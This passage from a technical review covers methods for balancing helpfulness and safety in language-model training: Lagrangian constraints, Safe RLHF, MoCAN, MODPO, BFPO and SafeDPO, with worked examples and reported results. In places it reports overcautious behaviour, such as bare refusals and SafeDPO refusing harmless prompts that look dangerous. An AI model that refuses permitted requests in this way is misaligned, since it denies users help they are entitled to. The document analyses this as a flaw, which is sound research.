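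$$v(a) = \frac{\sqrt{a^2 + (1-a)^2}}{\beta}\; \mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_a}\big[r_1(y) - r_2(y)\big].$$

The variance is over the policy's own answers. It is large when the policy often gives answers that favour one reward and also often gives answers that favour the other, and small when nearly all its answers are of one kind. In the address example, average safety rises with the weight at a rate of $\mathrm{Var}(r_S)/\beta$, which is 1.4 at weight 0, 2.2 at weight 0.5 and less than 0.1 at weight 2.

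Beta is in the denominator, so a weak penalty confines most of the front to a narrow range of weights. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of A falls from 96% at weight 0.25 to 1% at weight 0.5. A developer who tried only weights of 0, 1 and 2 would see one unsafe model and two nearly identical safe ones, and might wrongly conclude that no models exist between these extremes.

SURF starts with evenly spaced weights and trains a model at each. It measures the distances between neighbouring models' scores, uses them to estimate which weights would space the models evenly along the front, and continues training at the new weights. Jiang and colleagues tested it on the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained to summarise Reddit posts with one reward for quality and another for faithfulness to the source. With the same training budget, the longest gap between neighbouring models was 5.9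 times the shortest for evenly spaced weights and 2.9 times for SURF. The second ratio is a noisy estimate, with a standard deviation of 5.4 across batches of 64 prompts. Hypervolume was only slightly higher with SURF, at 4.03 compared with 3.76. Jiang and colleagues did not test SURF on helpfulness and safety, but the formula doesn't depend on what the two rewards measure.

### A floor on safety

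Most developers would find it easier to say how safe a model must be than to choose a weight. They can then maximise helpfulness among the policies that meet a floor $b$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_H] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_S] \ge b.$$

In the example, average safety is $1 - 3p$, where $p$ is the probability of A, so a floor of 0 limits $p$ to at most one third. The best policy under this floor gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.18 and 0.49. A weighted sum produces the same policy at a weight of about 0.69.

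That a weight gives the same answer as the floor is no coincidence. The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the constraint into the objective, with a price $\lambda$ on safety. The result is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_H] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_S] - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

At a fixed $\lambda$, the term $-\lambda b$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that maximizes the weighted sum with $w = \lambda$. The Lagrangian's value at that policy is called the dual function, $D(\lambda)$. For any policy that meets the floor, the last term of the Lagrangian is zero or positive, so every $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best result possible under the floor. The lowest value of $D$ is the tightest of these bounds.

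Strong duality means this tightest bound is exact. It holds here because the objective is concave in the policy's probabilities and the constraint is linear, provided that at least one policy exceeds the floor (the Slater condition). Wachi and colleagues note that such a policy is usually easy to find if helpfulness doesn't matter, since a model can refuse anything that might be unsafe. In the example, $D$ is 1.53 at $\lambda = 0$, 1.06 at 0.5, 1.02 at 0.69 and 1.11 at 1. At 0.69, the policy has an average helpfulness of 1.15 and a KL penalty of 0.13, and the difference of 1.02 equals $D$.

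The slope of the dual function at $\lambda$ is the average safety of the corresponding policy minus the floor. A negative slope means the policy is below the floor and $\lambda$ should rise. At the minimum, the policy just meets the floor, and that value of $\lambda$ is the multiplier. If training on helpfulness alone already meets the floor, the multiplier is zero. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best achievable objective falls as the floor rises. Raising the floor from 0 to 0.1 in the example lowers that objective by about 0.07, or $0.69 \times 0.1$.

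The correct multiplier is just a weight, but it depends on everything else in the problem, so the developer can't pick it once and keep it. Suppose a new reference model gives A a probability of 0.8, and B and C 0.1 each. With the old weight of 0.69, the trained policy gives A two thirds of the time and has an average safety of −1. Meeting the floor now takes a weight of about 1.15. Raising beta to 2 with the original reference model also breaks the floor, because the stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to its unsafe starting point.

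Wachi and colleagues describe a further problem, which they call the scalarisation fallacy. Without the KL penalty, always giving A is best if the weight is below one third, and always giving C is best if it is above. At exactly one third, the two tie and every mixture of them is equally good. The best policy under the floor gives A a third of the time and C the rest, but no weight makes it the only best policy. The KL penalty removes such ties, though with a small beta the policy is still very sensitive to the weight.

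### What an average lets through

In the example, a third of the answers are still A, which is dangerous. The policy meets the floor because two safe answers, each with a reward of 1, cancel out one dangerous answer with a reward of −2. Few developers would accept this for a request that might come from a stalker if they had written the requirement out in words.

The average is also taken across prompts. Suppose half the training requests are for bread recipes and half are for addresses, and every answer about bread has a safety reward of 1. The address answers can then average −1 without breaking the floor. The multiplier drops to 0.23, and the probability of A rises to two thirds. Adding harmless prompts has made the model more dangerous, even though the floor is the same. A developer who sets a floor on the average should apply it separately to risky prompts.

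One remedy is a stricter floor. Holding A to 1% in the original example requires a floor of 0.97, which takes a multiplier of about 2. Another remedy is to require every answer to be safe. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) subtract a fixed penalty from the reward of every answer labelled unsafe. As the penalty grows, the optimal policy approaches one that never gives an unsafe answer and otherwise follows the helpfulness reward. If this penalty replaces the safety rewards in the example, a penalty of 5 leaves A with 2.6%, and an unlimited penalty leaves only B and C, at 27% and 73%. Very large penalties make training numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues get much of the effect by changing the labels in the training data instead.

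Banning every answer labelled unsafe also removes harmless answers that were mislabelled, however useful they are. A limit on average harm is less sensitive to these mistakes.

Other researchers have kept a constraint on the model as a whole but strengthened it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that *Safe RLHF* does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and adds a high-probability guarantee. A later method, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). Neither change helps when the model that scores safety is wrong.

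### Safe RLHF and the moving multiplier

*Safe RLHF* was, as far as its researchers knew, the first work to apply constrained reinforcement learning to preference training. It pairs a reward model for helpfulness with a cost model of the kind described in the previous section. The researchers' initial goal was for every answer to have a cost of at most zero, meaning no harmful answers. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, they instead limited the average cost, and they could tighten that limit by hand.

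They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. After each policy update they also updated the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C,$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. They estimated the average cost with a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. If answers are too harmful, $J_C$ is positive and the multiplier rises. If the model is safer than required, the multiplier falls and training can concentrate on helpfulness. The logarithm keeps the multiplier above zero.

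In the example, if $\lambda$ starts at 1 with a learning rate of 1, and the policy reaches its optimum between updates, the multiplier goes from 1 to 0.60, then 0.67, then 0.69. In real training, the multiplier's path is less regular because the policy is still changing when the multiplier is updated. *Safe RLHF* used learning rates between 0.01 and 0.04.

Its implementation also departs from the textbook Lagrangian by dividing the combined loss by $1 + \lambda$, which stops a large multiplier from producing very large updates, and by attaching half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. As a result, a higher multiplier strengthens both the weight on safety and the pull towards the reference model, relative to helpfulness.

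The researchers ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a version of the first LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. In each round they generated three to six answers per prompt, collected new labels, and trained new reward and cost models before training the policy. From the second round, they also attacked the current model and added the prompts that produced harmful answers. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, so the later models had to be well inside the safe region on average.

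Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. On the Elo scale, which turns pairwise wins into ratings, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for safety according to human judges, and 245 and 268 according to GPT-4. A lead of 240 points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. These gains are large, but Alpaca-7B was easy to improve because it had little or no previous safety training. The new attack prompts and labels in each round probably contributed a good deal too, so the results don't isolate the effect of the constraint.

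A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to doing that. The researchers trained models with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on cost. In GPT-4's evaluation, the two lowest and three highest weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the moving multiplier.

This result is somewhat puzzling. By strong duality, the constrained problem has the same optimal policy as a weighted sum with the right weight, so a moving multiplier shouldn't beat every fixed weight if training reaches the optimum. The advantage may come from the path training took, or a good weight may have fallen between the tested values. It may also come from the judgements, since GPT-4 may have counted polite refusals as helpful. The experiment is decent evidence that a moving multiplier saves the developer from searching for a weight,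 but weaker evidence that it reaches results no fixed weight could.

The cost model's zero point mattered. Safety improved much less when the researchers used the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost. With a cost model trained only on comparisons, the algorithm couldn't determine whether the policy had met the limit.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update rule to train models that take images as well as text. The approach takes a lot of compute because the developer has to train and run several large models at once. Adjusting the policy and the multiplier together also doesn't always converge.

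### Computing the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, found a way to avoid moving the multiplier during training. Substituting the optimal policy into the Lagrangian gives the dual function in closed form:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r_H(x,y) + \lambda\,(r_S(x,y) - b)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right].$$

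The formula uses only answers from the reference model, so a developer can estimate it before training anything. With one constraint, $D$ is a convex curve in a single variable, and gradient descent finds its minimum quickly. In the address example, the developer samples answers from the reference model, scores them, and finds that the curve is lowest at 0.69.

The rest of their method, MoCAN, is a single round of DPO. The developer takes pairs of answers, scores each answer with the weighted sum at the computed multiplier, and draws a label for each pair from the Bradley-Terry model. DPO on these artificial labels then trains the policy towards the one that the constraint calls for. The same scored answers can serve for other floors and other values of beta, so trying a different target doesn't require sampling again. (A developer can also reach the same policy in two stages, with helpfulness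 first and safety second, as a later section explains.)

Huang and colleagues state the safety floor as a required improvement over the reference model. In the example, the reference model's average safety is −0.5, so a floor of 0 is a required improvement of 0.5. This is useful because preference labels determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant, which cancels in the difference between the two models.

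They tested MoCAN on the same Alpaca-7B model, using the reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF*. They set eight required improvements in safety, from −1.4 to 5.4, computed a multiplier for each from 1,000 prompts with 128 answers each, and trained a model with each multiplier. The measured improvements were close to the predictions, and the models nearly satisfied their constraints. The predictions and measurements came from the same cost model, so the experiment shows that training hit its target on that model's scale. In a separate comparison judged by GPT-4 Turbo, MoCAN gave the best safety at any level of helpfulness among the methods tested, which included plain DPO and the first-round *Safe RLHF* model.

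The estimate of the multiplier stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict floors. This is probably because a strict floor depends on answers that the reference model rarely gives. If a small sample contains almost no answers that are both safe and helpful, the calculation compensates by putting a higher weight on safety. This error is on the cautious side, but it makes the trained model less helpful.

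A second version, PECAN, uses no reward models. The developer first trains one model with DPO on helpfulness and another on safety, then uses their implicit rewards as the two scores. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, which Huang and colleagues attribute to implicit rewards that poorly reflect the true preferences.

Computing the multiplier first seems the better choice for a developer who already has reward models and a fixed reference model. It takes little compute and shows, before training, how much helpfulness the model will lose under a given safety floor. Adjusting the multiplier during training can still correct for the gap between the ideal policy and the one training produces, which the calculation leaves out.

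### Rules that switch or rank objectives

Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and combined their scores with a rule instead of a fixed weight. If a prompt was tagged as a possible safety risk, or if an answer's safety score fell below a threshold, the reward was the safety score. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

Such a rule ignores the safety reward for ordinary requests, so a recipe gets no extra reward for caution. For risky requests, however, it can make bare refusals more likely. In the address example with a threshold of 0, if the prompt has no tag, A receives its safety reward of −2, while B and C receive their helpfulness rewards of 0 and 1. The resulting probabilities are 0.07, 0.25 and 0.68. With a tag, all three answers receive their safety rewards, and the probabilities become 0.05, 0.48 and 0.48. The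 tag makes the dangerous answer only slightly less likely but nearly doubles the probability of a bare refusal, because C no longer receives a higher reward than B for being more helpful.

Developers must also set the tag and the threshold by hand. *Safe RLHF* cites Llama 2 as an example of an approach that is hard to adapt quickly to new uses because it requires manual adjustment.

A strict ranking of the objectives avoids weights too. In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) want a model to reach an acceptable level of safety or honesty before helpfulness counts. They have the model score its own answers and build preference pairs in which the safer answer is preferred and helpfulness decides ties. In the example, this gives the order C, B, A.

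The order depends on B and C being exactly tied on safety. If B scored even slightly higher, it would beat C no matter how much more helpful C was. The stated goal of an acceptable level of safety doesn't have this flaw, since both answers would pass and helpfulness would decide between them. Anyone who builds pairs this way should score safety coarsely, or treat all answers above the threshold as equal.

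The same paper criticises fixed weights for ignoring context. A weight that suits a hospital pharmacist's question about medication may be too permissive for an anonymous user who sounds distressed, and one that suits the distressed user would be too cautious for the pharmacist. The mathematics allows the weight to vary, because setting a separate floor for each prompt gives each its own multiplier, which would be zero for the bread recipe and 0.69 for the address request. Llama 2's tag is a crude version of this, with only two settings.

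The difficulty is in knowing the context. A user can claim to be a pharmacist, and the address request reads the same whether a friend or a stalker sends it. Weights that vary with the prompt also make a model harder to test, because the developer has to check the process that picks the weight as well as the behaviour at each weight. They seem most useful where the context comes from a source that the user can't change, such as the company that deploys the model. (Some methods vary the weight during training for a different reason, to reduce conflict between gradients, which a later section covers.)

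### Rewarding safe partial answers

All of these targets can favour an answer like C, but only if it scores high enough on helpfulness. More recent training research explicitly aims for such answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of this work that moves beyond bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives, partly because training a model to refuse can leave it with only a shallow habit of refusing.

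*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) presents OpenAI's version, safe-completion training. Refusal training teaches the model to comply or decline based on whether the request is acceptable, whereas safe-completion training focuses on whether the output is safe. The model first learns from examples of reasoning about the written safety policy. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards answers that do what the user asked or help indirectly, for example by suggesting a safe alternative. The approach suits dual-use requests, where the same information could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose and the user's intent is unclear.

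One reward that behaves in this way is the product of the two scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.5 and 1. The products are 0, 0 and 0.5, so only C gets any reward. With these smaller rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives C 98% of the time. An answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward however helpful it is, whereas in a weighted sum enough helpfulness can make up for a lack of safety.

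Multiplying the scores also has a weakness. It ranks the bare refusal no higher than the dangerous answer, since both score zero. If the safety model gave A even 0.1, A would beat B. The developer can avoid this by giving a refusal some credit for indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a pointer to another source. This is one reason to reward that kind of helpfulness explicitly. Moderate harms also need careful grading, because a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.6 would beat C by 0.6 to 0.5. The safety scale therefore has to reflect how serious a harm is, not only how likely it is.

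OpenAI reports that safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, made the remaining failures less severe and substantially increased helpfulness. It found this both in controlled experiments and when comparing GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse unsafe requests. The controlled experiments are better evidence because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training. They support judging the answer rather than the request, but they don't show which formula for combining the safety and helpfulness scores is best.

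## Training on both objectives at once with a margin in the DPO loss

After choosing a weight for safety, a developer still has to train a policy on the weighted sum of the objectives. This usually means training a reward model for each objective and running reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of their scores. MoCAN replaces the reinforcement learning with DPO but still needs both reward models. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which needs only one. MODPO runs DPO on the preference labels for one objective and adds the reward for the other to the loss as a target margin, which sets how far apart the implicit rewards of the two answers should be.

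### Deriving the margin

Suppose the developer has safety labels and a reward model for helpfulness. MODPO uses two weights, $w_H$ and $w_S$, which add up to 1. Taking logarithms of the closed-form solution for the weighted sum gives

$$w_H\, r_H(x,y) + w_S\, r_S(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The labels in hand depend on $r_S$, so the next step is to solve for it:

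$$r_S(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{w_S} \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{w_H}{w_S}\, r_H(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{w_S} \log Z(x).$$

As in ordinary DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w_S}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right] - \frac{w_H}{w_S}\big[r_H(x,y_w) - r_H(x,y_l)\big]\right)\right].$$

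Here $y_w$ is the safer answer, and the last term is the target margin. The policy's implicit reward has to represent both objectives, so what remains after subtracting the helpfulness part should match the safety labels. When all the weight is on safety, the margin is zero and the loss is plain DPO.

### How the margin changes each update

In the earlier example of the request for the acquaintance's address, the safety labels rank both B and C above A. At the start of training, the sigmoid factor in the gradient depends only on the target margin. With both weights at 0.5, B has a target margin of −2 because it is 2 points less helpful than A, so its factor is 0.12. C is 1 point less helpful than A, so its margin is −1 and its factor is 0.27. MODPO also divides beta by the weight on safety, which doubles every update in this example.

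| Safety label | Target margin | Starting factor | Size of the first update, in units of beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| C over A | −1 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Either pair in plain DPO | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model therefore begins to learn the safe partial answer more than twice as fast as the refusal. B and C are equally safe, but C gives up less helpfulness. The combined reward is 1 point higher for C than for A, but only half a point higher for B than for A, whereas plain DPO on safety labels would treat the two pairs alike. If training reaches the optimum with $\beta = 0.5$, the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.17, 0.22 and 0.61. A weight of 1 on safety with $\beta = 1$ gave the same policy in the previous section, because halving $\beta$ and both weights together does not change the closed-form solution.

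This result depends on the judges disagreeing some of the time. A safety gap of 3 means about 5% of labels should favour A over C. If every label favours C, the loss keeps pushing the two answers further apart, as in ordinary DPO, because the margin changes the size of each update but not its direction.

That matters more when the labels are for helpfulness and the margin comes from safety. A label that puts A above C then has a starting factor of only 0.05, because A is 3 points less safe, but the small update still favours A, the dangerous answer. The policy moves towards C because 27% of judges find C more helpful, and their labels have a starting factor of 0.95. If a dataset has only one label for each pair, the correction has to come from similar pairs where the judges chose the safer answer.

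### Data, procedure and results

MODPO has two stages. The developer first trains a margin reward model on one dataset, or uses a public reward model, and then trains the policy on preference pairs from the other dataset. They repeat the second stage for each choice of weights, using the same margin model each time. The loss takes two more lines of code than DPO's.

In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues reversed the roles the labels have in the example. They first ran DPO on safety labels, then trained the policy on helpfulness labels, using the first model's implicit reward as the margin. The first model is also the endpoint of the front where all the weight is on safety. Results were similar when they swapped the roles of the two datasets or used an explicit reward model for the margin.

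The margin model can score any answer, so MODPO doesn't need people to label the same answers twice and can be used even on HH-RLHF. This risks having the margin model score text unlike its training data. The scale of its scores also matters, as in any weighted sum.

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on Alpaca-7B with 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, at six settings of the weights. In one experiment they relabelled the data with two existing reward models and scored the results with the same two models, which tests whether training reaches its target. MODPO's front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. MODPO did better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning slightly better on safety, perhaps because a policy easily produces refusals while sampling its own answers. In a second experiment they trained on the human labels and used GPT models as judges,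 and MODPO again had the better front. Each MODPO model took 4.0 GPU-hours to train, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning.

MODPO also consistently beat a simpler method that uses a weighted sum of the DPO losses for the two sets of labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that learning from two noisy sets of labels at once may hinder training. The results should also differ for a mathematical reason: when both labels apply to the same pair, adding the losses averages the probabilities of the labels, not the rewards. In the example, 95% of safety labels and 27% of helpfulness labels favour C over A. The average is 61%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.45, while averaging the rewards gives a gap of 1. A large safety gap counts for less in the simpler method because a probability can't rise above 100%.

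The experiments had no human evaluation and did not measure over-refusal, so the evidence that MODPO saves compute is stronger than the evidence that it balances helpfulness and safety well.

Dividing by the weight can produce large gradients when the weight is small. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, trained models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on helpfulness comparisons with safety as the margin, using weights of 0.01 for helpfulness and 0.99 for safety. The division would have multiplied both terms in the loss by 100, so they removed it. If they left the rest of the loss unchanged, this also changed the target, and the optimal policy would maximise $r_H + 0.99\, r_S$. That counts the two rewards almost equally, although the nominal weights differ by a factor of 99.

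Saha and colleagues' main contribution is automated data collection. Their method generates attack prompts suited to the current model, scores its answers with other models, and runs MODPO on about 1,000 new pairs at a time. They report 17.1% better safety on attack prompts than MODPO achieved with about 70,000 human preference examples, while using up to 11 times less training data. Both results used MODPO, so the comparison shows the benefit of fresh, model-specific data rather than of the loss.

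### Putting the second objective into the labels

The second objective can also be added by changing the preference labels. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Constrained DPO (C-DPO), which Liu, Sun and Zheng proposed in 2024, subtracts a multiple of the cost from the helpfulness reward and relabels the pairs by the combined score. This requires both a reward model and a cost model.

MoCAN draws the labels at random in the Bradley-Terry proportions, so they reflect the size of the score differences. If the higher-scoring answer always won instead, then in the address example C would beat B at any multiplier, C would beat A at multipliers above one third, and B would beat A at multipliers above two thirds. Multipliers of 1 and 10 would therefore produce identical labels and identical models.

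*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* does without reward models. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, call the method BFPO. It needs a helpfulness comparison for each pair and a label on each answer marking it as safe or unsafe. The researchers rank answers in four groups. Safe and helpful answers come first, then safe but less helpful ones, then unsafe and unhelpful ones, and finally answers that are helpful in doing harm. If $y_1$ is the more helpful answer, $y_2$ the less helpful one, and $I$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, the label for a pair is

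$$g(y_1, y_2) = \tfrac{3}{2}\, I(y_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, I(y_2) - \alpha.$$

The constant $\alpha$ shifts all the labels together:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Label with α = 0 | Label with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | unsafe | 1.5 | 1 |
| safe | safe | 1 | 0.5 |
| unsafe | unsafe | 0 | −0.5 |
| unsafe | safe | −0.5 | −1 |

Zhang and colleagues set the shift to 0.5. Without it, the method would push the model harder to prefer the more helpful of two safe answers than to prefer a safe answer over a more helpful unsafe one.

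The loss makes the policy's log-ratios match these labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BFPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} - \frac{g(y_1, y_2)}{\tau}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\tau$ plays the part of beta. Because the loss is squared, each pair has a finite target that can be positive or negative. If A is more helpful than C but unsafe, the target is negative and the update favours C, even if every judge found A more helpful. MODPO can't do this with a single label.

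In the address example, the labels put B and C each 1 point above A but also put C half a point above B, so the three targets can't all be met. If the pairs are equally common, the best compromise puts C 1.17 points above A and B 0.83 points above A, which keeps the responses in the right order. At $\tau = 0.1$, the resulting policy answers with C 97% of the time and with B nearly all the rest.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their loss has the same solution as reinforcement learning on a reward that multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term, with constants added so that neither term cancels the other. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness examples from UltraFeedback, whose answers they all treated as safe, and 30,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2.0 and safety as the share of harmless answers to prompts that invite harm. Their baselines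 included identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared loss and the same target for every pair.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.9% |
| DPO, both kinds mixed | 14.71 | 39.7% |
| IPO, both kinds mixed | 13.15 | 89.8% |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 95.2% |
| BFPO with α = 0 and without balanced batches | 15.59 | 88.8% |

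BFPO is clearly better than DPO on mixed data, but IPO achieves most of the improvement without BFPO's labels. The last row is also close to IPO on safety. The full method takes equal numbers of examples from the two datasets in each batch, and this balancing and the shift account for its remaining lead on safety. In this experiment, BFPO's labels seem to matter less than the squared loss.

A second experiment gives more support to the labels. Zhang and colleagues took Zephyr-7B-beta, a model already trained for helpfulness, and collected 1,500 prompts that had produced harmful answers. Training on these prompts with BFPO raised the share of harmless answers from 62.9% to 88.8%, compared with 74.4% for DPO and 72.8% for IPO. Helpfulness rose too, from 10.99 to 14.41. However, the classifier that labelled the new training answers also scored the trained models. Neither experiment measured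 over-refusal.

### SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, use the same two kinds of label as BFPO but aim for a policy that never gives an unsafe answer. This amounts to the unlimited penalty from the previous section, so a safe answer should beat an unsafe one every time. Their method starts from helpfulness comparisons and applies three rules:

- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
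- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both answers are unsafe, the pair drops out.

In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs used earlier to illustrate conflict rates, these rules would swap 160 pairs and discard 150. DPO on the remaining pairs needs no reward model or cost model. The theory assumes that the reference model gives some probability to safe answers, such as refusals, for every prompt, and that the safety labels are correct. A wrong label on a mixed pair (one safe answer and one unsafe) can reverse the preference.

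Kim and colleagues add a margin $\Delta$ for mixed pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \Delta\,(h_l - h_w)\big)\big],$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, and $h$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. With $\Delta = 10$, the setting in their main experiments, the gradient factor for a mixed pair starts at almost exactly 1 instead of 0.5. It falls to 0.5 only when the reward margin reaches 10. They also prove that $\Delta$ doesn't change the optimal policy. For a mixed pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, with or without the margin, and for other pairs the margin is zero. In practice training stops long before the gap is infinite, so $\Delta$ mainly affects how quickly the model moves away from unsafe answers.

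Unlike MODPO, SafeDPO treats a refusal and a safe partial answer alike when each is paired with an unsafe answer. In the address example, the pairs "B over A" and "C over A" have the same label, margin and starting update. The model can learn to prefer C to B only from pairs where both answers are safe. Training data with few such pairs would do little to teach the model to offer more than a refusal.

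The main experiments trained a version of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs. A cost model rated 97.2% of SafeDPO's answers harmless, and GPT-4 rated all of them harmless. With the same settings on models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the cost model rated between 95.5% and 97.9% of each model's answers harmless.

Kim and colleagues also added the margin to other versions of DPO, which helps separate the margin's effect from that of the swapping. They set the helpfulness scale so that the starting model scores 0 and a model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10.

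| Training | Helpfulness, no margin | Harmless, no margin | Helpfulness, Δ = 10 | Harmless, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 10.00 | 38.6% | 9.18 | 51.6% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 9.04 | 50.5% | 8.82 | 62.1% |
| DPO on safety labels | 1.04 | 76.8% | 3.43 | 93.9% |

SafeDPO with the same margin scored 4.86 for helpfulness. Removing the bad pairs, as in the second row, is much less effective than swapping them, because the model then sees no examples of a safe answer beating a more helpful unsafe one. In the third row, the margin improves both scores and brings them fairly close to SafeDPO's. This is stronger evidence for the margin than the paper's summary suggests, although SafeDPO is still ahead on both measures. Even without a margin, SafeDPO was about as safe as *Safe RLHF*. A margin of 50 made the model less helpful, probably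 because the factor stays near 1 and training keeps lowering the probability of answers that are already very unlikely.

Kim and colleagues also trained MoCAN models with multipliers from 0.1 to 2, and only 40% to 50% of their answers were harmless. A higher multiplier would presumably have made them safer, so the comparison isn't at equal safety. PECAN, the version without reward models, gave harmless answers 90.6% of the time at a multiplier of 3.2, but its helpfulness was only 0.61.

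Human judges gave SafeDPO lower marks for helpfulness than GPT-4 did. Five annotators rated answers to 100 test questions and were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness. They found 94% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 50% helpful, nearly the same as the 93% and 50% for *Safe RLHF*. For the starting model, they found 43% of answers safe and 87% helpful. GPT-4 had given SafeDPO the highest helpfulness score, which again suggests that GPT-4 counts safety as part of helpfulness.

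Scores from reward models can also be misleading. When Kim and colleagues evaluated both methods with reward and cost models nearly identical to those used to train *Safe RLHF*, *Safe RLHF* scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3, but that lead disappeared with other evaluators.

SafeDPO's largest drawback appeared on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts that look dangerous. SafeDPO refused 12.4% of these fully or partly, compared with 3.2% for *Safe RLHF* and 2.4% for Wachi and colleagues' two-stage method. On the benchmark's unsafe prompts, all of SafeDPO's answers were harmless, compared with 84.5% and 86% for the other two. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict constraint, but it forbids only unsafe answers, and a question about killing a character in a video game can be answered safely in many ways. The refusals more likely come from how the model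 generalises from training data in which many prompts invite harm. If so, adding harmless prompts with helpful answers might reduce them without weakening the constraint.

### Is the safety margin a heuristic?

Nguyen and colleagues criticise SafeDPO for adding its margin as a heuristic rather than deriving it from the objective. The proof that $\Delta$ leaves the optimum unchanged doesn't answer this, since it shows only that the margin does no harm once training is complete. They derive the margin from the penalised reward described in the previous section, with $K$ as the penalty for an unsafe answer. With $h$ marking unsafe answers as before, the loss on helpfulness labels is

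$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + K\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big].$$

This is SafeDPO's formula with $\Delta = K$. The MODPO derivation gives the same formula when the second reward is a fixed penalty and both rewards have a weight of 1. The margin is therefore the number of points of helpfulness that an unsafe answer loses.

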